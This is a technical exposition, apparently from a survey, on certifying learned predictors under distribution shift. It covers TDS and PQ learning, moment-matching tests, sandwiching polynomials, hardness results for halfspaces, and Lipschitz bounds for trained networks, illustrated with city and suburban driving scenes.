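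Assuming light tails is therefore riskier than assuming hypercontractivity, which affected only completeness. A developer who wrongly assumes light tails may accept a predictor whose guarantee doesn't hold. The training data cannot confirm the assumption, because it concerns inputs too rare to appear in a realistic sample.

Completeness is easier to guarantee. If the distribution hasn't shifted, the learner accepts once the sample moments are close to their true values, and exponential tails would be enough for that. Hypercontractivity isn't needed, because an object that appears in one scene in a million barely affects the difference between moments unless its coordinates are very large.

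The test is fragile when it checks high-degree moments. Suppose the suburban scenes are Gaussian except that one in a million lies at distance 20 along some direction. These rare scenes raise the tenth moment in that direction by about 10 million. A learner with enough data to see them would reject, although they can add at most 0.002·M to the root-mean-square error of a clipped predictor.

### Why the degree must grow almost linearly with the radius

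Enlarging the ball makes training inputs outside it rarer, but it also raises the degree of p*, which makes its values there larger. The proof works only if the first effect wins. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the contribution of the outside inputs to the average of p*² is at most the square root of

E[p*(x)⁴] · Pr[|Px| > R]

For fixed k, the first factor is at most exponential in ℓ·log ℓ, and the second shrinks exponentially in R^(1+γ). If ℓ is proportional to R·log R, then ℓ·log ℓ is of order R·(log R)², which R^(1+γ) exceeds for every γ > 0 once R is large enough. If ℓ grew like R², ℓ·log ℓ would be of order R²·log R. This would eventually exceed even the R² from Gaussian tails, so enlarging the ball would make the bound worse.

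The degree bounds from the previous section for Lipschitz and sigmoid networks both grow slowly enough with R. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers, composing polynomials could give a degree of order R², so the learner has to approximate the whole network at once.

The same comparison shows how γ affects the degree. If we ignore logarithms and keep k fixed, the degree is ℓ = gR, where g contains the remaining dependence on the network and the accuracy. The tail's decay outweighs the polynomial's growth once R^(1+γ) exceeds gR, so R must be about g^(1/γ), and the degree is about g^(1+1/γ). Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026) obtain the same exponent, 1 + 1/γ, for a related construction in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*.

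| γ | Exponent 1 + 1/γ | Degree when g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gaussian) | 2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 10¹¹ |

At γ = 0, both sides of the comparison grow in proportion to R, and no radius works once g is large.

This breakdown comes partly from the proof and partly from a real limit. Lubinsky (2007), in *A Survey of Weighted Polynomial Approximation with Exponential Weights*, describes a problem that Bernstein posed in 1924. When errors at x are weighted by exp(−|x|^α), the problem is whether polynomials can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function whose weighted values vanish at infinity. They can exactly when α ≥ 1. Good polynomials therefore still exist at α = 1, which corresponds to γ = 0, though the argument above does not find them.

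The obstacle is more serious for α < 1. Lubinsky notes that the moments of a distribution with density proportional to exp(−|x|^α) determine it only when α ≥ 1. With heavier tails, some other distribution has the same moments of every degree, so no moment test could detect a shift from one to the other, however much data it used.

### What the test costs

The running time is polynomial in dˢ and (log(1/δ))ˢ. For L-Lipschitz activations,

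s = (k · log(M/ε) · (WL)ᵗ⁻¹/ε)^(c/γ)

and for sigmoids,

s = (k · log(M/ε) · Wᵗ⁻² · (t·log(W/ε))ᵗ⁻¹)^(c/γ)

where c is an unspecified constant and t is again the depth. (The printed theorems have log M, which would make s zero at M = 1. The proof has log(M/ε).) Since γ appears in the exponent of an exponent, the time grows extremely fast as γ approaches 0.

With unbounded inputs, the base of the exponential becomes d, the number of coordinates. For a single ReLU, the factor 2^O(1/ε) of the bounded case becomes d raised to a power of 1/ε. The statistical-query lower bounds for Gaussian inputs have the same form, so a learner that aims for opt + ε probably can't do much better. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that their running-time bound is new even for ordinary learning, because earlier algorithms with a similar running time required exactly Gaussian inputs.

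The running time is no longer polynomial for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids. With k = 10, W = 2, M = 1, ε = 0.01 and c/γ = 1, s is about 490. The width k had no effect in the bounded case, but here it determines how large Px typically is and how fast the polynomial can grow.

The kernel, which made the bounded case efficient, saves nothing here. The number of reference points it needs grows as the fourth power of A, the largest value of K(x, x). For a Gaussian input with 100 coordinates, |x|² is about 100, so at degree 5

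K(x, x) = 1 + 100 + 100² + … + 100⁵

This is about ten billion, the same as the number of products in the full feature list. The kernel would therefore replace the list with a far longer one. Shrinking the ball to the k relevant directions would help, but the learner doesn't know which directions those are, and the kernel depends on the whole input.

The learner therefore computes the moments directly. Inputs with 100 coordinates have about 4.7 × 10¹³ different moments of degree up to 10. At eight bytes each, they take up about 375 terabytes, and the learner has to update all of them for every test scene. These moments are enough only for polynomials of degree up to 5, because the transfer lemma needs moments of twice the polynomial's degree. Polynomials of degree 2 would need about 4.6 million moments, which a laptop could handle.

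Low degrees don't give useful accuracy, though. Stretching the interval from [−1, 1] to [−5, 5] multiplies the best approximation error for a ReLU by five, to about 0.7/ℓ. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes a degree of about 70, and with 100 coordinates there are more than 10⁶⁹ moments of degree up to 140. The bound on test inputs outside the ball also requires moments up to a minimum degree. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, j is about 11, so the learner has to check about 10²⁴ moments of degree up to 22, even if ℓ is 1.

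The required precision is equally demanding. With ε = 0.1, ℓ = 5, 100 coordinates and coefficients of at most 1, the transfer lemma needs a tolerance Δ of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ to keep the change below ε′². For moments of this kind, an average over N scenes typically has an error of at least about 1/√N, so N would have to be around 10⁴⁹. The algorithm's own settings for B and Δ are even stricter. As with the kernel algorithm, a sharper analysis might reduce these sizes.

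Some certificates require far fewer moments. Klivans and colleagues (2024) certify a halfspace with Gaussian training inputs in time d^O(log(1/ε)), if the same halfspace labels both distributions perfectly. If both labels appear often enough in the training data, the learner can locate the boundary very precisely and count the test inputs whose label is still in doubt. If one label is almost absent, the boundary must lie far from the origin. The learner then always predicts the common label and uses moments of degree about log(1/ε) to confirm that few test inputs lie beyond the boundary. It needs moments only to bound the number of distant inputs, not to transfer a fitted polynomial from one distribution to the other.

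### Polynomials above and below a classifier

Work on moment matching for networks builds on earlier work on classifiers, which polynomials cannot approximate uniformly. A halfspace jumps from −1 to 1 at its boundary, but a polynomial is continuous, so it must be off by at least 1 somewhere near the jump, whatever its degree.

Klivans and colleagues (2024) use a pair of sandwiching polynomials instead. These satisfy

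p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x

and the gap between them is small on average over the training distribution. At particular points, the gap may be large. The inequalities hold everywhere, so they also hold for every test input, with no ball and no assumption about the test distribution. The gap is itself a polynomial, so matched moments keep its mean square small on the test inputs. Since f lies between the two polynomials, p_down must then be close to f on the test inputs as well. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022), had proved a similar fact for the average gap. If the moments of a new distribution match closely enough, each polynomial stays within 2ε of f on average there.

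The 2024 algorithm matches moments, fits a polynomial to the training labels and outputs its sign. Its test error is provably at most 32λ + ε, where λ is now a sum of two misclassification rates. For a halfspace with Gaussian inputs, it takes time d raised to a power of about 1/ε². The proof needs the mean square of the gap to be small, not just its average, because the distance between the fitted polynomial and p_down also has to carry over to the test inputs, and the square of that distance is a polynomial while its absolute value is not. Later work on classifiers removed this requirement.

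At the boundary of a halfspace, p_up must be at least 1 and p_down at most −1, so the gap there is at least 2. Unlike uniform approximation, sandwiching therefore requires that few training inputs lie near the boundary, since otherwise the average gap can't be small. Suppose one coordinate counts the pedestrians in a scene and is 0 in 90% of the city scenes. A classifier that outputs 1 when this count is above 0 and −1 otherwise has all of those scenes exactly on its boundary, so the average gap is at least 1.8, whatever the degree. Results for halfspaces typically exclude such cases by assuming anti-concentration, meaning that the probability of |w·x − b| ≤ r is at most a constant times r for every direction w and threshold b. The Gaussian satisfies this assumption.

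A Lipschitz network does not need this condition because it has no jump. A ReLU with its corner at zero pedestrians is hard to approximate there, but a polynomial of high enough degree is within ε even at the corner, so the share of city scenes at that point can be 1% or 90%. The certificate for networks therefore assumes only that the training inputs have light tails. They may have whole-number coordinates or lie on a plane.

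Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of no direct relationship between uniform and sandwiching approximation when they wrote their paper. In 2026, Klivans and colleagues constructed sandwiching polynomials from uniform ones. They first replace the classifier's jump with two steep ramps, one above the classifier and one below. Each ramp has width ρ, so the two differ only at inputs within ρ of the boundary. If the probability of such an input is at most σρ for a constant σ, then setting ρ = ε/(2σ) makes the average gap between the ramps at most ε. The ramps have Lipschitz constant 4σ/ε, which is 40 for σ = 1 and ε = 0.1.

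The construction then takes the uniform approximation p₁ of the upper ramp, with the same growth bound as for networks, and adds two terms:

p_up(x) = p₁(x) + ε + ε·(2|x|/R)²ⁿ

The constant ε lifts the polynomial above the ramp inside the ball. The last term is at most ε within radius R/2, and for large enough n it outweighs p₁ outside the ball, so p_up stays above the ramp there too. Because the input distribution has light tails, the average of this fast-growing term stays small. The construction of the lower polynomial is symmetric. For arbitrary yes-or-no combinations of k halfspaces under Gaussian inputs, this construction reduces the degree needed for a fixed accuracy from exponential in k to about k⁵.

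Only the ramps depend on how many training inputs lie near the boundary. Their slope grows as the average gap ε shrinks, so the classifier requires a higher degree than a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant. Under Gaussian inputs, the degree in this construction is of order 1/ε⁴, up to logarithms, compared with order 1/ε² for the network.

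## A single threshold neuron with no assumption on the training data

Every certificate so far has required the training inputs to be either bounded and hypercontractive or light-tailed. A developer can't confirm either condition from data, so a distribution-free learner, meaning one that works for any training distribution, would be preferable.

The simplest test case is a halfspace, which is a single neuron with a step output. The labels are exact, meaning that some halfspace f labels every city and suburban scene correctly, so opt = λ = 0. If the learner accepts, its classifier must misclassify at most a fraction ε of the suburban scenes. Without shift this is easy, because linear programming can find a halfspace that fits exact labels in polynomial time, whatever the input distribution.

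In May 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues showed that certifying halfspaces for every training distribution probably takes more than polynomial time. Their proof uses PQ learning, a model in which the learner can refuse to classify individual inputs.

### Refusing one input at a time

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues introduced PQ learning in 2020. The letters stand for the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. A PQ learner receives the same data as a TDS learner, but it never rejects the test data as a whole. It returns a classifier h and a selector g, which accepts or refuses each input. With probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions must hold:

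- on at most a share ε of the test inputs, g accepts and h is wrong;
- g refuses at most a share ε of the training inputs.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, explain that no learner can guarantee few refusals on the test distribution, so the guarantee limits refusals in the city even though the developer wants predictions in the suburbs. If the city and the suburbs have no scenes in common, the city labels may give no information about the suburban ones. When the distributions overlap, the limit on city refusals also restricts suburban refusals. For example, if no event's probabilities under the two distributions differ by more than 0.05, and ε = 0.02, the selector refuses at most 7% of suburban scenes.

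The first condition is weaker than it looks, because it counts errors as a share of all test inputs. If the selector refuses 98% of the suburban scenes, the classifier can be wrong on all of the other 2% and still meet the condition with ε = 0.02.

Klivans and colleagues (2024) proved that a PQ learner always yields a TDS learner. One such TDS learner runs the PQ learner, measures the share of test inputs that g refuses, and accepts if that share is at most about 2ε. When it accepts, the classifier is wrong on at most about 3ε of all test inputs. If the distribution has not shifted, g refuses test inputs as rarely as training inputs, so the learner accepts. The converse is harder because a TDS learner accepts or rejects the whole batch without indicating which scenes caused the decision.

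### From one verdict to a rule for every input

Suppose a TDS learner uses m test inputs. If it nearly always accepts the suburban scenes, its classifier already solves the PQ problem, with a selector that refuses nothing. Suppose instead that it often rejects them. It must still accept a batch of new city scenes with high probability, because there is no shift in that case. So its verdict distinguishes, at least weakly, a batch of m suburban scenes from a batch of m city scenes.

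A hybrid argument turns the learner, which distinguishes batches of scenes, into a test that distinguishes single scenes. For example, a learner that takes batches of m = 1,000 scenes might accept 99% of city batches but only 49% of suburban ones. Replacing the scenes in a city batch with suburban scenes, one at a time, lowers the probability of acceptance by 0.5 over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.0005. The batches before and after that replacement differ in one position. With suitable fixed scenes in the other 999 positions, the learner accepts slightly more often when the scene in the remaining position comes from the city. In general, this advantage is of order 1/m. Klivans, Patel and colleagues find the position and the fixed scenes by trying many candidates and checking each on fresh samples.

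An advantage of 1 in 2,000 is almost useless alone, but boosting algorithms combine many weak rules into an accurate one. The best-known, AdaBoost, reweights the data after each round and looks for a new weak rule. That fails here because the TDS learner may accept the reweighted data. If it does, it returns a classifier accurate on the reweighted suburbs, which may differ greatly from the real ones, and provides no new distinguisher.

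Klivans, Patel and colleagues instead adapt martingale boosting (Long and Servedio, 2005), which sorts inputs rather than reweighting them. It sorts them with a branching program, whose nodes are arranged like pegs on a board. A scene enters at the top and moves left or right at each node until it stops. Moving left and then right leads to the same node as moving right and then left, so row t has only t nodes. The algorithm builds the program from the top down, as follows.

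1. If city scenes rarely reach a node, stop there and refuse. If suburban scenes rarely reach it, stop there and predict anything.
2. Otherwise, run the TDS learner on the city and suburban scenes that reach the node. If it nearly always accepts, stop there and predict by a majority vote of the classifiers from several runs.
3. If it rejects too often for that, turn it into a weak distinguisher, which sends scenes that look like city scenes to the right and the others to the left.
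4. In the last row, refuse every scene in the left half and predict anything in the right half.

The nodes that refuse contain few city scenes, so the selector stays within its limit. The nodes that output an arbitrary label contain few suburban scenes, so their mistakes add little to the total error there. At the remaining nodes, the TDS learner's guarantee covers the suburban scenes.

Step 3 needs a correction because a distinguisher that accepts 90.1% of city scenes and 90.0% of suburban ones would send about 90% of both to the right. Randomly changing about 44% of its acceptances to rejections makes the two directions equally common overall, with city scenes very slightly more likely to move right and suburban ones very slightly more likely to move left. Over T rows, this bias moves a scene about T/m steps, while random variation moves it about √T steps. The bias dominates once T is well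 above m², and the proof takes T = C·m²·log(1/ε) for a constant C.

For any class of yes-or-no functions, the resulting theorem turns a distribution-free TDS learner with error ε into a PQ learner whose error and refusal rates are both of order ε. The running time grows by a large factor, polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and m, which here also counts the training examples. With m = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and C = 1, the program has about 4.6 million rows, and labelling one scene may require running the TDS learner once for each row. The theorem is mainly useful for transferring hardness results from one learning model to the other.

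The TDS learner has to be distribution-free because each node receives only a piece of the original distributions, and a piece of a Gaussian may not resemble a Gaussian. Conditions that every input satisfies, such as lying in a ball, still hold on each piece. Klivans, Patel and colleagues leave open whether the equivalence holds for a fixed training distribution. For constant-depth logical circuits with uniformly random bits as training inputs, an efficient TDS learner exists, but they knew of no efficient PQ learner.

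They also prove a version for noisy labels. If the TDS learner has an error of order λ + ε, the PQ learner has an error of order λ/η + ε and refuses a share of order η + ε of the training inputs, where the developer chooses η. With λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the error is of order 0.1. No PQ learner can avoid dividing by η, because all the label noise might fall on a rare type of city scene that most suburban scenes resemble. That type might make up slightly more than a share η of the city data, which is too much to refuse.

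### Why certifying a halfspace is hard

Kalai and Kanade had already shown that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable learning, a problem with noisy labels but no shift. A reliable learner must almost never answer yes when the label is no. Subject to that, it must miss hardly more yes labels than the best function in the class that never makes this mistake. (The full definition also requires the same with yes and no exchanged.)

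A PQ learner can solve this problem if we give it the inputs labelled no as training data and the inputs labelled yes as unlabelled test data. We answer no when the learner accepts an input and predicts no, and yes otherwise. The learner refuses or misclassifies few training inputs, so we rarely answer yes to an input labelled no. It agrees with the best function on nearly all the test inputs it accepts, so we miss only slightly more yes labels than that function does.

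Reliable learning is hard even for conjunctions, which output yes when all of several conditions hold, such as "dark and raining". This is because a reliable learner for conjunctions could be used to learn DNF formulas, which output yes when at least one of several conjunctions does, such as "dark and raining, or icy and bending". Suppose a DNF formula with s conjunctions generates the labels. None of its conjunctions outputs yes on an input labelled no, and at least one outputs yes on 1/s or more of the inputs labelled yes. A reliable learner for conjunctions would therefore find a rule with few false alarms that covers about 1/s of the inputs labelled yes. Such a rule is slightly better than guessing, and ordinary boosting combines many of them into an accurate classifier.

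So a polynomial-time reliable learner for conjunctions would learn DNF formulas in polynomial time from any input distribution. Valiant posed that problem in 1984, and it was still open in May 2026. There is evidence that no such algorithm exists, since it would contradict an assumption that random logical formulas are hard to refute.

Conjunctions are halfspaces. For inputs made of zeros and ones, "x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1" is the same as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.5. The sum is always a whole number, so with d coordinates every input is at least 1/(2√d) from the boundary, or 1/(2d) after rescaling the inputs to fit in the unit ball. This gap, called a margin, usually makes halfspaces easier to learn, but it doesn't help enough here. A distribution-free TDS learner for halfspaces with this margin, running in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, would certify conjunctions, and by the two equivalences it would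 then learn DNF formulas.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues note that, without a margin, certifying halfspaces to accuracy ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces. When they wrote, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm even for an intersection of two.

With exact labels and no shift, a conjunction is easy to learn. The learner starts with every possible condition and removes each one that a positive example violates. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from certification, whereas for a single ReLU it seemed to come from fitting noisy labels.

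Certification can be easier than learning from arbitrary labels. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn the parity functions mentioned earlier from arbitrary labels, and some cryptographic systems rely on this being hard. Kalai and Kanade nevertheless give an efficient PQ learner for parities when the labels are exact. It uses linear algebra to determine the label of any input that is a sum of training inputs modulo 2, and its selector refuses all other inputs. In the distribution-free setting, certification with exact labels thus lies between ordinary learning with exact labels and learning with arbitrary labels in difficulty.

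### Asking for labels of chosen inputs

Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid the hardness by letting the learner make membership queries, which return the label of any input it chooses. The learner must make all its queries before it receives the test inputs. With these queries, it can PQ learn halfspaces in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and log(1/δ), with no assumption on either distribution.

A halfspace through the origin gives each input x the label sign(w·x), where w and all inputs to be classified have length 1. The learner draws Gaussian points, asks for their labels, and averages each point multiplied by its label. By symmetry, this average converges to a positive multiple of w, so the learner can rescale it to estimate w. If the estimate v is within γ/3 of w, then v·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3 for every input x. The learner therefore predicts sign(v·x) if |v·x| ≥ 2γ/3 and refuses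 otherwise. Its predictions are then always correct, and it never refuses an input with |w·x| ≥ γ.

If most training inputs lie very close to the boundary, this rule refuses most of them. The learner first applies a Forster transform, which is a linear map followed by rescaling every input to length 1. The transform spreads the inputs so that they cover all directions about equally. At least a 1/(4d) fraction of them then satisfy |w·x| ≥ 1/(2√d), where w is the halfspace's direction in the new coordinates. The learner applies the safe rule to these inputs, sets them aside, and repeats the process on the rest until it has covered all but about an ε fraction of the training data. If too many inputs crowd into a subspace, it works within that subspace first. A test input goes through the same sequence of rules, and the learner refuses it only if every rule does.

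The number of queries is polynomial but large. With d = 100 and γ = 1/(2√d) = 0.05, the printed formula gives over 500 million for a single round, even with a failure probability of 0.1. The queries are also Gaussian vectors, which need not correspond to any real scene, so a program that computes the labels could answer them, but a person who scores photographs hardly could. For deeper networks, cryptographic results by Chen, Gollakota and colleagues show that queries are not enough in the worst case.

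### What this means for networks

The equivalence theorem covers only yes-or-no functions, but a halfspace with a margin is close to being a Lipschitz neuron. A ramp that rises from −1 to 1 across the empty strip around the boundary can replace the halfspace's step, since the two agree on every input outside the strip. For a conjunction with inputs in the unit ball, the ramp has a slope of at most 2d, or 200 when d = 100.

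The following is an inference from this, not a published theorem. If a TDS learner certifies such a neuron with a root-mean-square error of at most ε, the sign of its prediction is wrong on at most a fraction ε² of the test inputs, because every wrong sign means an error of at least 1. A learner that did this for every training distribution, in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the slope, would certify conjunctions and so learn DNF formulas. Certifying steep neurons therefore probably requires either an assumption about the training inputs or more than polynomial time. The kernel algorithm is consistent with this, because its running time is exponential in the slope divided by ε.

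This argument does not apply to the sigmoid networks with a polynomial-time certificate, because their inputs and first-layer weight vectors have bounded length, which keeps each neuron's slope fixed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume hypercontractivity for these networks so that their test will pass when nothing has shifted. No published result in this line of work settles whether real-valued networks need this assumption, but the following argument suggests that they don't if the inputs are bounded.

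The existing test compares kernel features, whose coefficients may be enormous, so it has to bound a ratio. The coefficients of the polynomials themselves are not enormous. The fitted polynomial p̂ and the polynomial p* that approximates the best joint network both have coefficient vectors of squared length at most B. Their difference is therefore the inner product of ψ(x), the list of products of coordinates, with a vector u of squared length at most 4B. This permits a simpler test:

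1. Let Ψ and Ψ′ be the averages of ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ over N training inputs and N test inputs.
2. Accept if the largest eigenvalue of Ψ′ − Ψ is at most ε²/(4B).

If the test accepts, the mean square of p̂ − p* on the test sample exceeds its mean square on the training sample by at most 4B · ε²/(4B) = ε². The distance between the two polynomials therefore grows by at most ε, and the rest of the error bound follows as before. The learner can compute the eigenvalue from the kernel values between sample points, without writing out ψ(x).

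The test must also pass when nothing has shifted. The squared entries of each matrix ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ sum to K(x, x)², which is at most A². Averages of N such matrices typically differ by an amount of order A/√N for any input distribution, including one with rare objects. So N of order A²B²/ε⁴ is enough. With A = B = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁸ before constants, compared with more than 10⁷³ in the published formula.

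The conclusion agrees with an earlier result by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that a class of yes-or-no classifiers has an efficient PQ learner if some efficient algorithm can find the classifier in the class that best fits arbitrary labels under any distribution. The kernel method likewise finds the best fit among polynomials with short coefficient vectors. For unbounded inputs, the proof still assumes light tails to keep the polynomial approximation accurate on average.

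### Noisy labels and the factor of 3

Under Gaussian training inputs, the certificates for halfspaces from the previous section take time d^O(log(1/ε)) with exact labels and d raised to a power of about 1/ε² with noisy ones. In ordinary learning, a statistical-query algorithm needs time d^Ω(1/ε²) to learn halfspaces to within opt + ε under Gaussian inputs, where opt is now the smallest share of labels that any halfspace gets wrong. It was unclear whether certificates also needed this much time with noisy labels.

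That lower bound did not apply to certification, because the standard definition requires an error of only 3·opt + ε when there is no shift. This is easy to achieve under Gaussian inputs, where polynomial-time algorithms reach an error of (1 + μ)·opt + ε for any constant μ > 0. The best lower bound for TDS learning was only about d^Ω(log(1/ε)).

Stavropoulos closes the gap with the stricter definition from the first section, whose benchmark is called shift multiaccuracy. It requires h to disagree with each f in the class on at most a fraction train(f) + ε of the test inputs, where train(f) is now the fraction of training labels that f gets wrong. The learner can estimate both fractions for any given f without test labels. The requirement is equivalent to h having a test error of at most λ + ε for every possible labelling of the test inputs at once.

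A small example shows what the stricter condition rules out. Suppose two classifiers f₁ and f₂ disagree on 20% of city scenes, and each is right on half of those. Both are right on all other scenes, so each has a training error of 10%. An ordinary learner might return f₁. Suppose also that the suburbs have the same scenes but f₂ labels them perfectly. Then λ is at most 10%, and f₁ has a test error of 20%, which the standard bound of opt + λ permits. The stricter condition rules out f₁ because it disagrees with f₂ on 20% of scenes, which is more than f₂'s training error of 10%. A predictor that tosses a coin wherever f₁ and f₂ disagree satisfies the condition for both and has an expected test error of 10%.

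Finding such a predictor for a whole class takes repeated calls to an ordinary learner for noisy labels. The TDS learner then averages h(x) times products of coordinates under each of the two distributions, and rejects if any of these averages differ too much between them. Stavropoulos shows that this procedure preserves the known running times for classes with low-degree sandwiching polynomials, including the exponent of about 1/ε² for halfspaces.

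When there is no shift, the benchmark becomes multiaccuracy, a notion from complexity theory and algorithmic fairness. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues had recently proved that an algorithm for multiaccuracy with error ε yields an ordinary learner with error opt + O(√ε) for the same input distribution. Putting √ε in place of ε in the lower bound d^Ω(1/ε²) for ordinary learning gives d^Ω(1/ε). This is the first bound of that form for TDS learning of halfspaces under Gaussian inputs, and it applies to statistical-query algorithms when ε is at least a certain power of 1/d. It leaves a gap between exponents of about 1/ε and 1/ε², and it concerns only the stricter definition.

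### Classes that are learnable but not certifiable

Some classes are hard to certify even with Gaussian training inputs, exact labels and unlimited computing time, because the learner would need too many samples. Klivans and colleagues (2023) proved a lower bound on the number of samples for convex sets and another for monotone functions of d bits, whose answer never changes from yes to no when a bit changes from −1 to 1. For monotone functions, with uniformly random training inputs and ε and δ of at most 0.1, a TDS learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test samples once d is large enough. Ordinary learners take roughly 2^(√d) time. For d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 10¹²⁰ samples for a TDS learner and 10³⁰ steps for an ordinary one.

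The obstacle is easiest to see for convex sets. Suppose the test distribution is uniform over a huge but finite collection of points drawn from a Gaussian. A learner with far fewer samples than the square root of the collection's size will probably see no point twice, so its test sample looks exactly like a Gaussian one and it has to accept. In high dimensions, even exponentially many Gaussian points are all corners of their convex hull, so the convex hull of any subset contains no other points from the collection. Almost no fresh Gaussian point falls into the subset's hull, so if the points in the hull are labeled "yes" and all others "no", the learner sees only "no" in training. If the subset is a random half of the collection, the learner can only guess the labels of the points it hasn't seen.

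Stavropoulos turns this kind of obstacle into a general characterisation using Rademacher complexity. When m training inputs are drawn and each is given a random label of 1 or −1, the Rademacher complexity at m is the average of the largest absolute correlation between the labels and the outputs of any function in the class. For convex sets, this complexity stays near 1 until m is exponential in d.

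If the complexity at m is at most ε, a sample size of about m times a power of 1/ε is enough for TDS learning under the stricter definition, with an error of order ε. If the complexity at m is at least a constant times ε, the learner needs on the order of √m samples, provided m is large compared with 1/ε² and the class contains the constant function 1 and the negation of each of its functions. This lower bound holds even with exact labels.

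Stavropoulos states all of these results for functions with values 1 and −1. One part carries over to real-valued networks by a short argument that is not in the paper. The kernel algorithm minimises the squared error over a convex set of polynomials that contains p*. For any convex set, the squared distance from the best fit to another member is at most that member's squared error minus the best fit's. So on the labelled examples, the distance between p̂ and p* is at most the error of p* alone. The original proof bounded this distance by the sum of the errors of p̂ and p*, which produced the separate opt term.

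The existing algorithm for bounded inputs therefore guarantees a test error of λ plus a multiple of ε, without any random choices. In the example of the first section, with an excess error of 0.05, the bound falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The lower bounds do not carry over in the same way, because the reduction from ordinary learning to multiaccuracy covers only yes-or-no functions. It is still unknown whether certifying a single ReLU with noisy labels must take time exponential in a power of 1/ε.

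## Why the certificates do not reach trained deep networks

Suppose the developer trains a large image network by gradient descent to score the risk in city scenes and wants a certificate for the suburbs. The algorithms described so far do not provide one, because they certify only a polynomial that they fit themselves. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report no experiments, so we can judge how far their guarantees are from trained networks only by putting realistic numbers into the guarantees' conditions.

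### Certifying a network that already exists

Stavropoulos restates a standard bound that applies to any predictor h, whatever its origin. For yes-or-no labels, with errors measured as shares of wrong answers, it is

test(h) ≤ train(h) + λ + disc(h)

The discrepancy disc(h) is the largest value, over all functions f in the class, of the rate at which f disagrees with h on test inputs minus the rate at which it does so on training inputs. Estimating it requires no labels, and for a fixed h the number of samples needed depends on the capacity of the class. The difficulty is computational, because the class has to be searched for the function that maximizes this difference. Gradient descent gives only a lower bound on disc(h), because it may miss an f with a larger difference, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

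For classes that polynomials approximate well, the matrix test of the kernel algorithm can replace this search. The argument for this is an inference from the published proof. Suppose the trained network h belongs to the class, and the developer trained it on data other than the samples used for the matrix test. Then h and the joint optimum f* are each within ε, on the ball, of some polynomial with a short coefficient vector. The matrix test covers every combination of features, including the difference between these two polynomials, so the same chain of inequalities gives a test error of at most train(h) + λ plus a small multiple of ε. The developer does not need to compute the polynomial that approximates h.

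The network must belong to a class with manageable degree ℓ and manageable bounds A and B, which is a bigger obstacle than the algorithm outputting a polynomial.

The last layer of a network can meet this requirement on its own. Suppose the developer freezes the earlier layers and treats their outputs, scaled to length at most 1, as the inputs. The rest of the network is then a linear function, which is already a polynomial of degree 1. If its coefficients, including the constant term, form a vector of length at most 1, then A = 2 and B = 1. For ε = 0.1, the difference test from the previous section has a threshold of 0.0025. Keeping the sampling error below that would take a few million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, which is realistic.

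However, λ is now defined over linear functions of the frozen features. If the city-trained layers produce the same features for a wet road and an icy one, no linear function of those features can separate the two, and λ may be large. Most of the problem now lies in λ, which nobody can measure without suburban scores.

### How large W is in practice

Certifying the whole network requires a bound on all of its weights. A layer that connects 512 neurons to 512 others has 262,144 weights. If their average absolute value is 0.02, the absolute values sum to about 5,200, so W must be at least that large. For a network of depth 5 with such layers and a 1-Lipschitz activation, the published bound on the Lipschitz constant is then about 1.7 × 10¹⁶.

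This is mostly an artefact of how W measures a layer. The proof depends on how much a weight matrix can lengthen a vector, which is called its spectral norm. The sum of absolute values is a safe but very loose upper bound on this norm. If the 262,144 weights were independent random numbers of the same average size, the spectral norm would be about 1.1. Trained weights are not random, and their spectral norms can be much larger, but the bound of 5,200 is still far too pessimistic.

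The approximation theorem itself uses only the Lipschitz constant Λ of the whole network, and gives a degree ℓ of order ΛRk/ε. If Λ were only 10, with k = 512, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and the unspecified constant set to one, ℓ would be about 51,200. The corresponding bound on the coefficients, (k + ℓ)^ℓ, would have about 240,000 digits.

### Measured Lipschitz constants

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proved that finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard, even with only two layers. Researchers therefore compute bounds on it. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compared two simple bounds. The lower bound is the network's steepest slope at any of the data points. The upper bound is the product of the Lipschitz constants of its layers.

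For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was already about 10²⁷ before training. Products of many factors easily become this large, and 50 layers with a constant of 4 each would give about 10³⁰.

Bounding the Lipschitz constant of even a single layer takes care. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) describes a layer of a smaller network, ResNet18, for which an earlier method gave a supposed upper bound of 2.03. This was too low, since the reference value was 2.05. Small errors like this can become large when the layers' bounds are multiplied together.

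Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the true value, at least near the data. They trained a small network on 45 points in a plane, where they could check the slope almost everywhere. The lower bound was 136, the upper bound was 389, and the steepest slope among a million closely spaced points was 144. For ResNet18, they took the 1,000 photographs at which the slope was steepest and averaged them in pairs. The slopes at the averaged images were higher than at the photographs, but less than twice as high.

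This is good evidence about typical behaviour, but it is not enough for a certificate. Suburban scenes may lie anywhere in the ball, including far from any city scene, and sampled slopes cannot prove a bound there, however many we take.

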